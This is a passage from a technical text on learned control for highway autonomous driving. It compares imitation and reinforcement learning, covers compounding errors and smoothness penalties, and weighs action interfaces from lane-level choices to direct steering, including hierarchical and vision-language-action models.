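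Squared error, as a training target, doesn't distinguish steering errors that accumulate from those that largely cancel out. A network that always steers half a degree too far left has the same squared error as one that alternates between half a degree too far left and half a degree too far right, 20 times a second. After one second at 30 m/s, the first has moved the car 1.3 metres off its line and the second about 7 centimetres.

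### What a classic controller would have provided

A direct policy has to learn to centre the car in its lane, which takes more than steering towards the centre. Suppose the network steers back by one degree for every metre of offset. The car accelerates towards the centre, arrives there with sideways speed, overshoots and turns back. In the bicycle model at 30 m/s, it would weave from side to side with a period of 2.7 seconds and never settle, and any steering delay would make the swings grow.

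To damp this motion, the network has to ease off the steering once the car is heading back, so its output must depend on heading as well as position. The steering controller in highway-env does this with its second proportional term. Bojarski and colleagues first tested their network on a small wheeled robot, which followed a path for a few tens of metres and then drifted off. They suspected that the network had learned to correct its position but not its heading. Adding rotated images to the training data fixed the problem.

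The network also has to learn to brake smoothly. At 20 commands a second, it outputs 80 consecutive values during the four seconds of braking behind the truck, and these have to shrink gradually as the car nears the truck's speed. The Intelligent Driver Model produces a comparable sequence from one formula.

Braking is especially hard to learn by imitation. KE:SAI notes that in ordinary driving data, the current speed predicts most of the future speed. A network that relies on this shortcut maintains the car's speed and brakes too late when the car ahead slows down. Researchers call this the copycat problem. To address it, KE:SAI withheld the car's speed from the network during the first stage of training, so that the network had to learn to interpret the images first.

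### Errors that compound

A small steering error puts the car in a situation slightly unlike the recordings, where the next error is likely to be larger. Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, show that the total cost can grow with the square of the length of the task. Suppose the network errs with probability ε at each step while it is in situations that the expert also encountered. In the worst case it never recovers from its first error, so an error at step t spoils all the remaining T − t steps. The expected number of bad steps is then about

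ε · T² / 2

Suppose a network outputs steering and acceleration 20 times a second and makes one error per 100,000 steps. If every step after an error is also bad, the network will make on average about 7 bad steps in a one-minute drive and about 720 in a ten-minute drive.

A method called DAgger (dataset aggregation) attacks the cause. Ross and Bagnell introduced it with Geoffrey Gordon in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (2010), where one of the tests was steering a car in a racing game. It works as follows:

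1. Train a policy on recordings of the expert.
2. Let the policy drive, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what the right action would have been in each of them.
4. Add these answers to the data, retrain the policy and repeat from step 2.

With DAgger, the upper bound on the number of mistakes grows only in proportion to the length of the task. But the method needs an expert to supply the correct action, and a person who isn't driving can hardly name the right wheel angle for a given instant. Ghalan and colleagues avoided this problem by using a pure pursuit controller as the expert. Their network learned from that controller but steers the simulated car without a steering controller.

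Repeatedly querying the expert may not be necessary. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) shows that adding random disturbances of a fixed size to the expert's actions can be enough in theory, because the recordings then include the expert's recoveries. ALVINN's shifted images had a similar purpose.

### Continuous actions and stability

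The quadratic bound assumes that the network usually matches the expert exactly. That is realistic for an action like "change left", but no network reproduces a wheel angle exactly. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proves that for such continuous actions the error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in a stable system, where disturbances die out by themselves. The result applies to any method that learns only from the expert's recordings and produces a smooth, deterministic policy.

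They illustrate the idea with a system in which the deviation x changes at each step according to

x_next = ±ρ·x + u

where u is the action and ρ is slightly greater than 1. The recordings don't reveal whether the sign is plus or minus. A smooth policy acts roughly like u = k·x near zero, so the deviation grows or shrinks by a factor of |ρ + k| or |ρ − k| per step. Whatever k is, at least one of these is as large as ρ. With ρ = 1.1, a deviation of 1 centimetre would become 6.7 centimetres after 20 steps and 138 metres after 100. This toy system is unstable to begin with. In the full proof the system is stable when left alone, and the learned corrections destabilize it.

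The theorem describes a worst case, so a steering network won't necessarily fail. It also assumes the learner doesn't know how the system responds to its actions, whereas engineers know very well how a car responds to steering. Simchowitz and colleagues prove that plain imitation works if the expert reliably corrects deviations and the recordings are spread widely enough around the usual path.

Their experiments point to another remedy, called action chunking, in which the network predicts several actions at once and carries them out before taking a new observation. On a difficult but stable test system, the error of a standard network that chose one action at a time grew steadily. A diffusion policy, which generates actions by gradually removing noise from random values, did better and improved further with chunks of four or eight actions. During a chunk the network doesn't react to its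 own errors, so the system has time to damp them.

A car, however, does not return to its lane by itself. A chunk of eight steering commands at 20 per second lasts 0.4 seconds, and at 30 m/s a half-degree steering error over that time moves the car 21 centimetres sideways. Chunks of raw steering commands are therefore a doubtful choice on a highway unless something else corrects the car while each chunk runs.

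A low-level controller can limit how quickly errors grow. In *Provable Guarantees for Generative Behavior Cloning*, Block, Jadbabaie and colleagues (2023) have the network predict short sequences of simple feedback controllers, each of which pulls the system back towards a planned path. If these controllers are stable and the network models the expert's behaviour well enough, the bound on the error no longer grows exponentially with the length of the task. On a simulated drone, a policy trained on one demonstration with such controllers and added noise in the data outperformed a policy trained on ten demonstrations without either.

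For highway driving, these results favour a network that plans several steps ahead and a stabilizing controller that follows the plan. The controller alone may not be enough, because the systems that Simchowitz and colleagues studied were already stable, and a network that adds its own correction at every step could still destabilize them.

### Learning by trial and error with continuous actions

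In reinforcement learning, the policy trains on the situations its own driving produces, so it practices recovering from its errors. Its input can be the same list of vehicle positions and speeds that a lane-level agent uses, but it can't compare every available action as Q-learning does, because steering and acceleration are continuous.

Actor-critic methods use two networks instead. The actor is the policy. The critic estimates the return Q(s, a) of taking action a in situation s. Delavari, Khanzada and Kwon (2025), in *A Comprehensive Review of Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, set out the equations for several versions that researchers have used in the driving simulator CARLA. In deep deterministic policy gradient (DDPG), the critic learns by shrinking the squared error

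( r + γ · Q_old(s′, μ_old(s′)) − Q(s, a) )²

This is the error from deep Q-learning, except that the actor's choice, μ(s′), replaces the maximum over a list of actions. Each update moves the older copies of both networks slightly toward the current ones, for example by 0.1% of the difference.

The actor learns from the slope of the critic's estimate. Suppose the actor brakes at 1 m/s² behind the truck, and the critic's estimate rises by 0.4 for each additional 1 m/s² of braking. The update then makes the actor brake slightly harder in this and similar situations. This continues until braking harder no longer raises the estimate.

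DDPG adds random noise to the actor's output during training to discover better actions. Independent noise at every step would mostly cancel out on a car, so the method commonly uses noise that changes slowly and pushes the steering one way for a while. The policy still has to find an entire lane change through this noise, including the opposite steering that straightens the car out at the end, whereas a lane-level agent gets a complete lane change from one random choice.

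Like deep Q-learning, DDPG tends to overestimate returns. To reduce this, twin delayed DDPG (TD3) trains two critics and uses the lower estimate. It also updates the actor less often and adds a little noise to the action in the critic's target, so that a narrow peak in the estimate has less effect. Soft actor-critic (SAC) also uses two critics, but its actor outputs a probability distribution over actions, and the training objective includes a bonus for keeping that distribution broad. This keeps the policy exploring until one action is clearly better.

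### Oscillation and jerk

A reward for speed, lane position and avoiding collisions does not penalise jerky driving. The network above that alternates between steering half a degree left and half a degree right stays within about 7 centimetres of its line for the first second, so it would lose almost no reward. But in the bicycle model, its sideways acceleration jumps by 5.2 m/s² twenty times a second. Its jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes, is about 100 m/s³, which passengers would not tolerate. The continuous actions in highway-env also allow sudden changes in forward acceleration, since a policy can switch from accelerating at 5 m/s² to braking at 5 m/s² from one step to the next.

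The usual remedy is to subtract a smoothness penalty from the reward, such as

λ₁ · (δ_t − δ_{t−1})² + λ₂ · (a_t − a_{t−1})²

where δ is the wheel angle, a the acceleration, t the current step, and λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the designer chooses. Squaring makes gradual changes cheaper. Turning the wheels by one degree in a single step costs λ₁, while spreading the same turn over ten steps costs a tenth of that. The policy also needs its previous action as an input, because otherwise the penalty depends on something it can't observe.

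If the weights are too small, the car still jitters, and if they are too large, the policy may brake too gradually when a vehicle cuts in. Designers can instead penalize the network for giving different outputs to nearly identical inputs, or smooth its commands before they reach the car. Smoothing adds a delay, which makes weaving worse. A penalty discourages abrupt changes but, unlike model predictive control, sets no fixed limit on them.

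### The case for direct control

Supporters of direct control argue that every hand-made interface discards information. A lane-level action in highway-env is one of five names and can't convey how urgent a lane change is or how close the decision was. The same applies to perception. Bojarski and colleagues describe a New Jersey road so heavily patched that hand-written rules for finding the lane would probably fail. PilotNet learned to detect the outline of a road without labelled outlines, using steering as its only training signal.

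A second argument is that training can improve every part of the system to make it drive better. The 2016 PilotNet paper points out that engineers choose intermediate goals, such as detecting lane markings, partly because people can understand them, and that meeting these goals doesn't guarantee the best driving. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) adds that errors accumulate across the interfaces of modular systems. In hierarchical control, the policy can learn to compensate for a poor steering controller, but training doesn't improve the controller itself.

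The third argument is that a direct policy isn't limited to listed speeds and manoeuvres. It can follow the truck at exactly 22 m/s, and it can abandon a lane change at any point, even if the designer never provided for that.

Each of these advantages depends on how engineers build and train the system. A direct policy that receives a list of vehicles cannot use information that the perception software left out. A network that imitates wheel angles is also training on an intermediate goal, and squared error is a poor measure of driving quality. Freedom of movement helps only if training covers the relevant movements. The 2016 network learned only from recordings of drivers staying in their lane, so it could not learn to change lanes. Xu and colleagues also note that early networks with direct control outputs struggled with rare situations. Measured comparisons are needed to determine whether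 the advantages outweigh the extra learning.

By 2020, NVIDIA had changed PilotNet's output from steering to a trajectory, which a separate controller followed. Bojarski and colleagues explain that the same steering angle leads to different paths depending on the car, the road surface and the road's sideways slope. A steering angle also reveals little about the car's planned path and is hard to combine with a separate obstacle detector. The best version in 2020 drove about 500 km on highways between takeovers, compared with about 10 km for early versions, though the team had also improved the network and the training data. They still argued that hand-made interfaces limit performance, although the trajectory is itself a hand-made interface between the network and the steering.

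## Interfaces between lane choice and steering

When NVIDIA changed PilotNet's output from a steering angle to a trajectory, it moved the boundary between the learned and classical parts of the system. The table lists seven possible boundaries, starting with the one where the policy controls the least. The sample outputs are for the car 60 metres behind the truck.

| Interface | Sample output | What classic software does | What that software can block |
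|---|---|---|---|
| Lane only | "Keep lane" | Sets the speed and steers | Driving too close to the truck; in some systems, an unsafe lane change |
| Lane and speed step | "Keep lane, slower" | Moves to the new speed and steers | Often only lanes that do not exist |
| Lane manoeuvre and continuous speed | "Keep lane", 22.4 m/s | Moves to that speed and steers | In some systems, manoeuvres and speeds outside safety limits |
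| Choice among a planner's trajectories | The trajectory into the space behind the faster car | Generates the trajectories and follows the one the policy picks | Any trajectory that fails a safety check, before the policy picks |
| Learned trajectory | A path that reaches 22 m/s in 4 seconds | Follows the path | Nothing, unless engineers add a check |
| Speed and position setpoints | 0.5 m/s slower, 0.1 m further left | Steers and accelerates towards the setpoints | In some systems, setpoints outside safety limits |
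| Steering and acceleration | 0.1 degrees left, −2 m/s² | Nothing | Nothing, unless engineers add a check |

### Lane choice with and without speed

*Discretionary Lane-Change Decision and Control via Parameterized Soft Actor-Critic* (Lin, Liu and Zheng, 2024) describes the lane-only interface as the usual one for learned lane changes. With this interface, the policy decides whether to change lane, and a car-following model sets the acceleration.

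One of the agents that Moghadam, Alizadeh and colleagues (2020) tested in *An End-to-end Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach* works this way. They kept the Intelligent Driver Model for speed because it already produces a continuous target speed, so they saw no need to divide speed into steps. A lower-level planner generates many candidate trajectories and discards those that would break a speed or acceleration limit or risk a collision. If it discards every trajectory into the left lane, the car stays in its lane even though the policy chose "change left".

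When the actions include speed steps, as in highway-env, the policy has to keep its distance from the vehicle ahead using a few fixed speeds. Lin and colleagues avoid fixed speeds with a hybrid action that combines a lane decision with a continuous acceleration. Their network outputs one acceleration and two weights, one for staying in the lane and one for changing, and the larger weight determines the lane decision. This policy controls acceleration directly but never steers, so speed and steering can use different interfaces.

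### Single, combined and hybrid options

De Cooman and Suykens built three versions of a highway driver from the same six options:

- "Emergency" brakes as hard as the safety limits allow and holds the car's sideways position. It is always available and lasts one time step.
- "Maintain" holds the current speed and sideways position for one time step.
- "Slower" and "faster" move to the next multiple of 2 m/s.
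- "Left" and "right" steer to the next lane centre on that side, which takes about five seconds for a full lane change at top speed.

The speed options use fixed multiples as target speeds because the learning method requires a target that depends only on the current situation. If "slower" meant 2 m/s below the current speed, the target would keep falling as the car slowed, and the option would never end. The truck's speed of 22 m/s happens to be one of the targets, but 23 m/s would not be.

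Except for "emergency", an option can start only if its target passes a braking test:

Δx + v_L²/(2b) − v_F²/(2b) > Δx_safe

Here Δx is the gap between two vehicles, v_L the speed of the one in front, v_F the speed of the one behind, b their maximum braking and Δx_safe the smallest acceptable gap. The current gap must also exceed Δx_safe. The test checks whether the vehicle behind could still avoid a crash if the one in front braked fully. For a lane change, the program treats the car as if it were already in the new lane, with everything else unchanged.

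Suppose b is 8 m/s² and Δx_safe is 10 metres. If the faster car is 45 metres back, the left side of the inequality is about 20 metres, so the "left" action is available. If the car is 20 metres back, the result is negative and the program blocks "left". The minimum gap is about 35 metres. MOBIL, with the settings used earlier, would require about 66 metres because it also limits how hard the other driver has to brake. The program repeats the test at every time step and ends a lane change that no longer passes.

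The single-option version runs only one option at a time, so the car can't change speed during a lane change. Behind the truck, it would hold 30 m/s for the five seconds it takes to move left, while the gap shrinks from 60 to 20 metres. It could not speed up for the car approaching from behind until the lane change was over.

The version with combined options runs one option for speed and one for sideways position at the same time. Each set has four options ("emergency" and "maintain" appear in both), which makes 16 pairs. When one option of a pair ends, the policy replaces it while the other continues. The car can now accelerate while changing lanes, but its speed still changes in steps of 2 m/s.

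The hybrid version keeps the options for sideways position but replaces the speed options with a continuous speed setpoint, which the policy updates at every time step. An actor network takes the traffic state as input and outputs a change in speed within the safe range. A critic network takes the traffic state and this change in speed as input and outputs one value for each sideways option, and the policy picks the available option with the highest value. This version earned the highest average reward in the paper's simulator.

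The policy therefore chooses a speed before it chooses a manoeuvre. The actor is trained to raise the sum of the values of all available manoeuvres. If 22 m/s is best for staying behind the truck and 32 m/s is best for overtaking, this objective could in principle favour a speed in between that suits neither. The policy sets a new speed at every step, so the compromise need not last long.

None of the three versions lets the policy abandon a lane change that is still safe. De Cooman and Suykens allowed this in smaller experiments, and the policy often aborted its lane changes. They suggest adding a penalty for each interruption, much like the one that stopped Hoel and colleagues' truck from driving between lanes.

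### Choosing among a planner's proposals

A lane-level list contains the same actions whatever the traffic looks like. Mirchevska, Hügle and colleagues (2020), in *Amortized Q-learning with Model-based Action Proposals for Autonomous Driving on Highways*, replaced it with a list that a classic planner draws up afresh. Each action is a gap, meaning the space between two vehicles in the same lane. The system works as follows:

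1. The planner generates possible trajectories for the next six seconds, assuming that the other vehicles hold their speeds.
2. It discards trajectories that break its limits on speed, acceleration or distance to other vehicles, and lists the gaps that the remaining ones reach.
3. A Q-network estimates the return of choosing each gap. Its input includes the gap's distance, relative speed, lane and length.
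4. The planner picks the best trajectory into the gap with the highest value, based on comfort, speed and how well the car fits.

The policy keeps its chosen gap until the car reaches it or the gap becomes unavailable. Its network takes the description of one gap at a time and outputs a single value, so it can handle any number of gaps, whereas an ordinary lane-level Q-network has one output per action and therefore a fixed number of actions.

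Choosing from proposals also avoids Q-learning's difficulty with continuous actions. An earlier method, amortized Q-learning, compares a limited sample of actions that a second network proposes. Mirchevska and colleagues use the planner's proposals instead.

In the truck example, with the faster car 45 metres back, the policy could choose between staying behind the truck, moving left ahead of the faster car and moving left behind it. If the policy's car held a steady 30 m/s, the faster car would need 7.5 seconds to draw level, so the policy's car could not move in behind it within six seconds. If the policy's car first slowed to the truck's speed, the faster car would pass in time. A lane-level policy could drive the same way, but it would have to choose "slower" now and "change left" later, and the first choice would not commit it to the second.

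Mirchevska and colleagues compared this gap-choosing agent with one that used the same planner but chose between keeping the lane and changing left or right. The two drove at similar speeds in random traffic, but only the gap-choosing agent escaped in two constructed scenes where slower vehicles boxed the car in. The other agent's lane changes had to take three seconds, and in at least one of the scenes no three-second change was feasible. It might also have escaped if its lane changes could have taken longer, so the result is stronger evidence against fixing their duration than against choosing between lane manoeuvres.

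The planner removes trajectories it predicts to be unsafe before the policy chooses, so the policy can't pick them. This protection depends on how accurate the planner's predictions are. They assume that other cars keep a constant speed, which is wrong when a car suddenly brakes.

In *Spatially and Seamlessly Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for State Space and Policy Space* (Kim and Jeong, 2021), the upper part also chooses a region between vehicles, and a learned lower part picks an exact target point within it. The network's two outputs always lie between 0 and 1 and represent a position inside the region, so the target can't fall outside. The car can aim for a point away from the lane's centre, whereas Mirchevska and colleagues' planner favours trajectories that end close to it.

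### Learned trajectories and setpoints

The main agent in the study by Moghadam and colleagues receives the recent positions of surrounding vehicles and outputs a final speed, a final sideways position and the time to reach them. These define a smooth trajectory, which a classic feedback controller follows. Moghadam and colleagues call the agent end-to-end, although it neither processes raw sensor data nor outputs steering commands.

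A common formula for the sideways part of such a trajectory is a fifth-degree polynomial. For a car that starts and ends without sideways motion, it is

d(t) = d₀ + (d_f − d₀) · (10τ³ − 15τ⁴ + 6τ⁵), with τ = t / t_f

where d₀ is the starting position, d_f the final position and t_f the duration. The highest sideways acceleration along the way is about

5.8 · |d_f − d₀| / t_f²

A lane change of 3.5 metres reaches a lateral acceleration of 0.8 m/s² if it takes five seconds and 2.3 m/s² if it takes three. The policy here determines how abrupt a lane change is by choosing its duration, whereas in highway-env the steering controller determines this.

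Setpoints are similar but cover only the next moment. De Cooman and Suykens used them for the agent they compared with their options. At every time step, the agent outputs a change in speed and a change in sideways position, and classic controllers steer and accelerate the car. The agent never has to learn to stabilize the car, so a comparison with it can't show how a policy that steers would have performed. Its setpoints are easy to mistake for direct control because they describe the agent as having continuous actions.

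### Hierarchies without a classic controller

The lower part of a hierarchy can also be a network. Duan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Decision-Making without Reliance on Labeled Driving Data*, trained separate steering and acceleration networks for driving in the lane, changing left and changing right, with rewards designed for each manoeuvre. A master network then learned when to use each manoeuvre. The lower networks output changes to the current steering and acceleration commands. These changes are limited to 0.8 degrees of wheel angle and 0.2 m/s² per step, at 40 steps a second, which prevents large jumps.

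Jin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Timescale Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Unified Behavior and Control of Autonomous Driving*, trained the upper and lower policies together. Once a second, the upper policy picks the current or a neighbouring lane, and a distance ahead. This hybrid action defines a target point, and a fifth-degree polynomial curve connects the car to it. Ten times a second, the lower policy receives this curve and the positions and speeds of nearby vehicles, and outputs steering and acceleration.

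Once the car has crossed the lane marking during a change to the left, the target lies in its current lane, and the instruction "left" is no longer correct. The program therefore recalculates the curve from the car's new position at every short step. The upper policy's reward is the average of the rewards that the lower policy collected while following its guidance, with a separate penalty for collisions and for leaving the road.

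The lower policy doesn't have to follow the curve, because its reward covers safety, speed and smooth commands but not closeness to the curve. It will use the curve only as far as that helps it earn reward. A "change left" from the upper policy is therefore weaker evidence of what the car will do than the same choice passed to a classic controller. In Duan and colleagues' design, the choice has more influence on the car's behavior because it determines which networks drive the car.

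In *Extensive Exploration in Complex Traffic Scenarios using Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Yurtsever and Redmill (2025) used a model-based planner only during training. The planner carried out the decisions of an upper policy while that policy learned to pick a target lane and a speed step. They then trained a lower policy to replace the planner. This lower policy chooses among nine pairs of steering and acceleration, with wheel angles of 3.6 degrees left, zero and 3.6 degrees right. In a simple model without tyre slip, with a wheelbase of 2.8 metres, an angle of 3.6 degrees gives a sideways acceleration of about 5 m/s² at their target speed of 15 m/s. At 30 m/s it would give about 20 m/s², more than ordinary tyres can deliver, so this set of actions would not suit a fast motorway.

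These systems are hierarchical, but during normal driving no classic controller steers the car. Hierarchy and classic control are therefore separate choices, and an argument for one doesn't automatically support the other. For example, splitting a decision into levels may make it easier to learn, but replacing a well-tested steering controller with a network still gives up that controller's stability. Jin and colleagues' safer variant combines learned and classic control. When it estimates a high risk, it calculates what the Intelligent Driver Model and a classic path-following controller would do, compares that action with the network's, and takes the one with the higher estimated value.

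### Models that name a manoeuvre in words

Some recent driving systems, called vision-language-action models, generate text as a step between the camera images and the trajectory. They build on networks trained on images and text. The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving* (2025) divides their text outputs for driving into manoeuvres, such as "stop" or "change lane", and series of future positions. Several models produce both.

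NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) presents one of the best-known models, which receives images from several cameras and the car's recent motion. The model first writes a short explanation that links a driving decision to its causes, then outputs a trajectory of about six seconds. *Latency Analysis and Optimization of Alpamayo 1 via Efficient Trajectory Generation* (2026) reports the model's standing instruction, which asks for the reasoning first and the trajectory second. In NVIDIA's road tests, which included city driving, the whole process took 99 milliseconds.

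The trajectory comes from a separate part of the network. As *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains, this part starts from random noise and refines it in several steps into a series of accelerations and curvatures, using what the language part has computed. Alpamayo-R1 produces 64 such pairs, spaced a tenth of a second apart. In simplified form, each pair (a, κ) advances the car's speed v, heading θ and position (x, y) like this:

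v_next = v + 0.1·a

θ_next = θ + 0.1·v·κ

x_next = x + 0.1·v·cos θ

y_next = y + 0.1·v·sin θ

Unlike a list of freely chosen positions, a path built this way can't jump sideways. The pairs resemble the output of a direct policy such as the 2016 version of PilotNet, which also produced a curvature. But PilotNet's curvature went directly to the steering, whereas these pairs define a path that a controller can steer the car back to if it strays.

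*DriveMA* (Zheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) replaces the long explanation with a single manoeuvre for the next five seconds, with one part for speed and one for direction. Rules derive the manoeuvre from each recorded trajectory, so nobody had to label the training data by hand. The model outputs a manoeuvre and then the future positions. During reinforcement learning, the same rules convert the model's own trajectory back into a manoeuvre, and the model receives a reward if this matches the one it output.

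Naming the manoeuvre first made the trajectories more accurate. On difficult scenes, it reduced the average error in the predicted position after five seconds from 4.02 to 3.62 metres for a model with 2 billion parameters. For a model with 9 billion, the error fell only from 3.62 to 3.49 metres, so the benefit may shrink as models grow.

In highway-env, the controller has to carry out the lane-level action it is given. A manoeuvre stated in words has less control over the car in these models, because a network reads the words and produces the trajectory, and training only encourages the two to agree. *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals* (2026) reports cases in which the stated reasoning of a later version, Alpamayo 1.5, changed while its trajectory stayed about the same.

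### Debris and roadworks

Suppose debris covers the right-hand 0.8 metres of a 3.5-metre lane. A 1.9-metre-wide car centred in the lane has 0.8 metres on each side, so its right side would brush the debris. Moving 0.4 metres to the left would leave 0.4 metres between the car and the debris, and the same between the car and the left lane line. By the polynomial above, the car can do this in two seconds with a sideways acceleration of no more than 0.6 m/s², which passengers would hardly notice.

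The five-action list in highway-env has no such movement. The car can slow down, but this doesn't get it past the debris, and stopping on a motorway is dangerous. It can change lane, but this takes about 150 metres at 30 m/s and requires a gap in the left lane, where the faster car may be. The nine-action list doesn't help either, because if half a lane change means half a lane's width, the car would end up with nearly a metre of its width in the left lane.

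A policy that outputs a trajectory, a position setpoint or steering can make the small shift if its input includes the debris. The Ford agent's 27 input numbers describe only the car itself and other vehicles, so changing its interface alone would not help.

Moghadam and colleagues simulated a similar situation, with two slow vehicles ahead driving off-centre. The lane-level agent and both hand-written baselines stayed behind because their trajectories ended at lane centres. The agent that output its own trajectory drove between the two vehicles. It scored higher than the lane-level agent on speed (87% compared with 72%) but lower on safety (36% compared with 62%). The safety score depends on the time to collision with a vehicle ahead. This was a single scene, but it shows that freedom to leave the lane centre also allows riskier driving.

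Roadworks cause a different problem when temporary markings shift the lane but the software still uses the old lane centre. If the lane shifts one metre to the left, the steering controller will accurately follow the wrong line, and the car will extend 20 centimetres over the temporary marking on its right. The policy can't correct the error because "change left" would move the target by a whole lane.

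A learned trajectory doesn't necessarily solve this. Moghadam and colleagues' agent measures its sideways position relative to the road and doesn't observe the markings, so it could make the same mistake. A policy with camera input could follow the temporary markings if it had learned from enough roadworks. Zheng and colleagues' model, which uses three front cameras, scored higher than earlier systems on a set of difficult scenes that includes construction zones. But the score covers many kinds of scene, so it doesn't show how well the model handles displaced markings. A lane-level policy would also handle them if its perception software supplied the correct lane centre, so performance in roadworks depends more on the input than on the action interface.

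### Extending the list

A designer could add "shift left within the lane" and "shift right within the lane" to the lane-level actions. This would solve the debris case, but the number of actions grows quickly. With three positions in each lane, the Ford agent's 12 actions would become 36, and with three durations for each movement as well, they would become 108. The policy needs experience with all of them. The designer also has to choose the size of the shift in advance, and 0.4 metres would be too little if the debris covered 1.2 metres of the lane. Moghadam and colleagues note that a planner with a finer grid of sideways positions could also have passed the off-centre vehicles, but it would have needed more computation.

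Another solution is to keep the policy's list of actions short and give the planner below it more freedom. While the policy selects "keep lane", a classic planner could treat the debris as an obstacle and steer around it within the lane. This requires no new learning, but engineers would have to write rules for how much clearance is enough and when to brake instead. Part of the tactical decision would also move from the policy to the planner.

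Zheng and colleagues tested whether a more detailed list of manoeuvres still helps when a model has to predict the right entry. They divided the speed part of the manoeuvre more finely, from one five-second instruction to five one-second instructions, which raised the number of different patterns in the training data from 4 to 221. The finer instructions led to more accurate trajectories when the researchers gave the model the correct pattern, but not when it had to predict the pattern itself, and they kept the single five-second manoeuvre.

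## Ease of learning and quality of driving

With any action interface, a policy with more freedom can in principle drive better but also has more to learn. Zheng and colleagues faced a similar trade-off with their finer list of manoeuvres. Supporters of hierarchical control argue that dividing control into levels makes learning so much easier that the car also ends up driving better. Two papers from 2016 make the theoretical case for this, while most of the experimental evidence comes from simulated traffic.

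### Rare accidents and noisy returns

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2016), in *Safe, Multi-Agent, Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Driving*, start from the fact that reinforcement learning maximizes average reward. Suppose an overtaking attempt earns a reward between −1 and 1, unless it ends in an accident, in which case the reward is −r. If accidents have probability p, they lower the average reward by p·r. With p = 10⁻⁶ (one accident in a million attempts) and r = 1,000, the reduction is only 0.001. A reckless policy could easily gain more than this by completing slightly more overtakes, and training would then favour it.

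To prevent this, the expected penalty p·r has to exceed any reward the policy could gain by driving recklessly. Two attempts without an accident differ in reward by at most 2, so p·r should be larger than 2. For p = 10⁻⁶, r = 10⁷ would be enough, since accidents would then lower the average reward by 10.

The trouble is that such a large penalty makes the returns extremely noisy. The variance of the return R is

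Var(R) ≥ p·r² − (p·r + 1 − p)² ≈ p·r²

With these numbers, the variance is about 10⁸, since p·r² is 10⁻⁶ × 10¹⁴ = 10⁸ and the term subtracted from it is only 121. The standard deviation is therefore about 10,000, while the rewards for a good overtake and a poor one differ by at most 2. Averaging over n attempts divides the standard deviation by √n, so it takes about 100 million attempts to estimate the average reward to within 1. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider an even lower accident rate, p = 10⁻⁹, for which the variance would be 10¹¹ with r = 10¹⁰. They also note that an accident happens on average once in 1/p attempts, so a program that learns from the average reward needs at least 1/p attempts.

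Long tasks add to the noise. The learning method here is policy gradient, which makes actions more likely if they preceded a high return. It changes the network in the direction

g = R · [ ∇log π(a₁|s₁) + … + ∇log π(a_T|s_T) ]

where π(a_t|s_t) is the probability that the policy gave to the action it took at step t, and ∇log π(a_t|s_t) is the direction in which to change the network's parameters to make that action more likely. The same return R multiplies every term, so each of the T actions gets credit or blame for the whole episode. In the paper's main example, a car drives 400 metres towards and through a merging area at 16 m/s and makes ten decisions a second, which gives T = 250. A well-timed lane change shares its credit with more than two hundred other decisions.

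Subtracting a typical return from R is a common way to reduce the noise. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues do this too, but they think it isn't enough, because rare accidents make the typical return just as hard to estimate.

### Desires and hard constraints

Their remedy is to learn only part of the policy. The learned part outputs Desires, which consist of a target speed, a sideways position and a label for each nearby vehicle. The position is either the centre of one of four lanes or a line between two of them. Depending on the label, the planner gives way to the vehicle, goes ahead of it or keeps some distance from it. With six vehicles nearby, there are 7 × 3⁶ = 5,103 combinations for every target speed. For the car behind the truck, the policy might choose 22 m/s, the centre of the right lane, "give way" for the faster car and "keep distance" for the truck.

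A planner that involves no learning then gives each possible trajectory for the next second a cost, depending on how well it fits the Desires. For example, if the label is "give way", the car should reach the point where the two paths meet at least half a second after the other vehicle. The cost is

max(0, t_other − t_car + 0.5)

where t_other and t_car are the two arrival times in seconds. Arriving 0.2 seconds after the other vehicle would cost 0.3. The planner picks the cheapest trajectory that also satisfies hard constraints, such as staying on the road and keeping clear of the predicted positions of other vehicles. The learned part can no longer cause the accidents that these constraints rule out, so the reward doesn't need an enormous penalty for them.

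To shorten the task, the policy splits it into a series of small decisions. It first decides whether to change lane, then whether to go ahead, push towards the lane marking or wait, then whether to change speed, and finally how to label each vehicle. Once it has decided on a lane change, the next two or three seconds are enough to judge the labels, so T falls from 250 to between 20 and 30. The policy can make the lane-change decision once a second instead of ten times, which reduces T for that decision to about 25.

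Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues tested the system on a simulated merge in which cars from both sides try to cross over. They call this a demonstration and don't compare the system with other methods.

The variance argument is sound, but it mainly supports hard constraints outside the learned part, which designers can use with or without lane-level actions. A lane-level policy that can order an unsafe lane change has the same problem with rare accidents, and a steering policy avoids much of this problem if a reliable safety filter checks its commands. The argument about long tasks favours manoeuvres over steering commands, because choosing manoeuvres takes fewer decisions. Designers can also reduce the variance by penalizing dangerous situations as well as accidents. Several of the experiments below do this, for example by penalizing following too closely, so the policy can learn to keep its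 distance without first crashing.

### How much data a system needs

In *On the Sample Complexity of End-to-end Training vs. Semantic Abstraction Training*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2016) make a related argument about how much training data each approach needs. They compare a single network that turns camera and radar data into steering and acceleration with "semantic abstraction", a system of separate modules that each perform a meaningful task, such as detecting vehicles.

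An engineer needs on the order of 1/ε examples to tell whether a system fails in a fraction ε of cases or in twice as many, because even at the higher rate the first failure appears after about 1/(2ε) cases on average. Training the system probably takes far more examples.

Modules can reduce this number if a failure requires several things to go wrong at once. For example, the car hits a vehicle it has failed to detect only if that vehicle is in a dangerous position (event z₂) and the detector misses it (event z₁):

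P(failure) = P(z₂) · P(z₁ | z₂)

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua assume that the detector is no more likely to miss a vehicle in a dangerous position than any other vehicle. They argue that close vehicles are easier to detect, and that unusual ones are more often at the side of the road than directly ahead. More generally, they assume that each event is at most c times as likely after the earlier ones have happened. If a failure requires T such events, then

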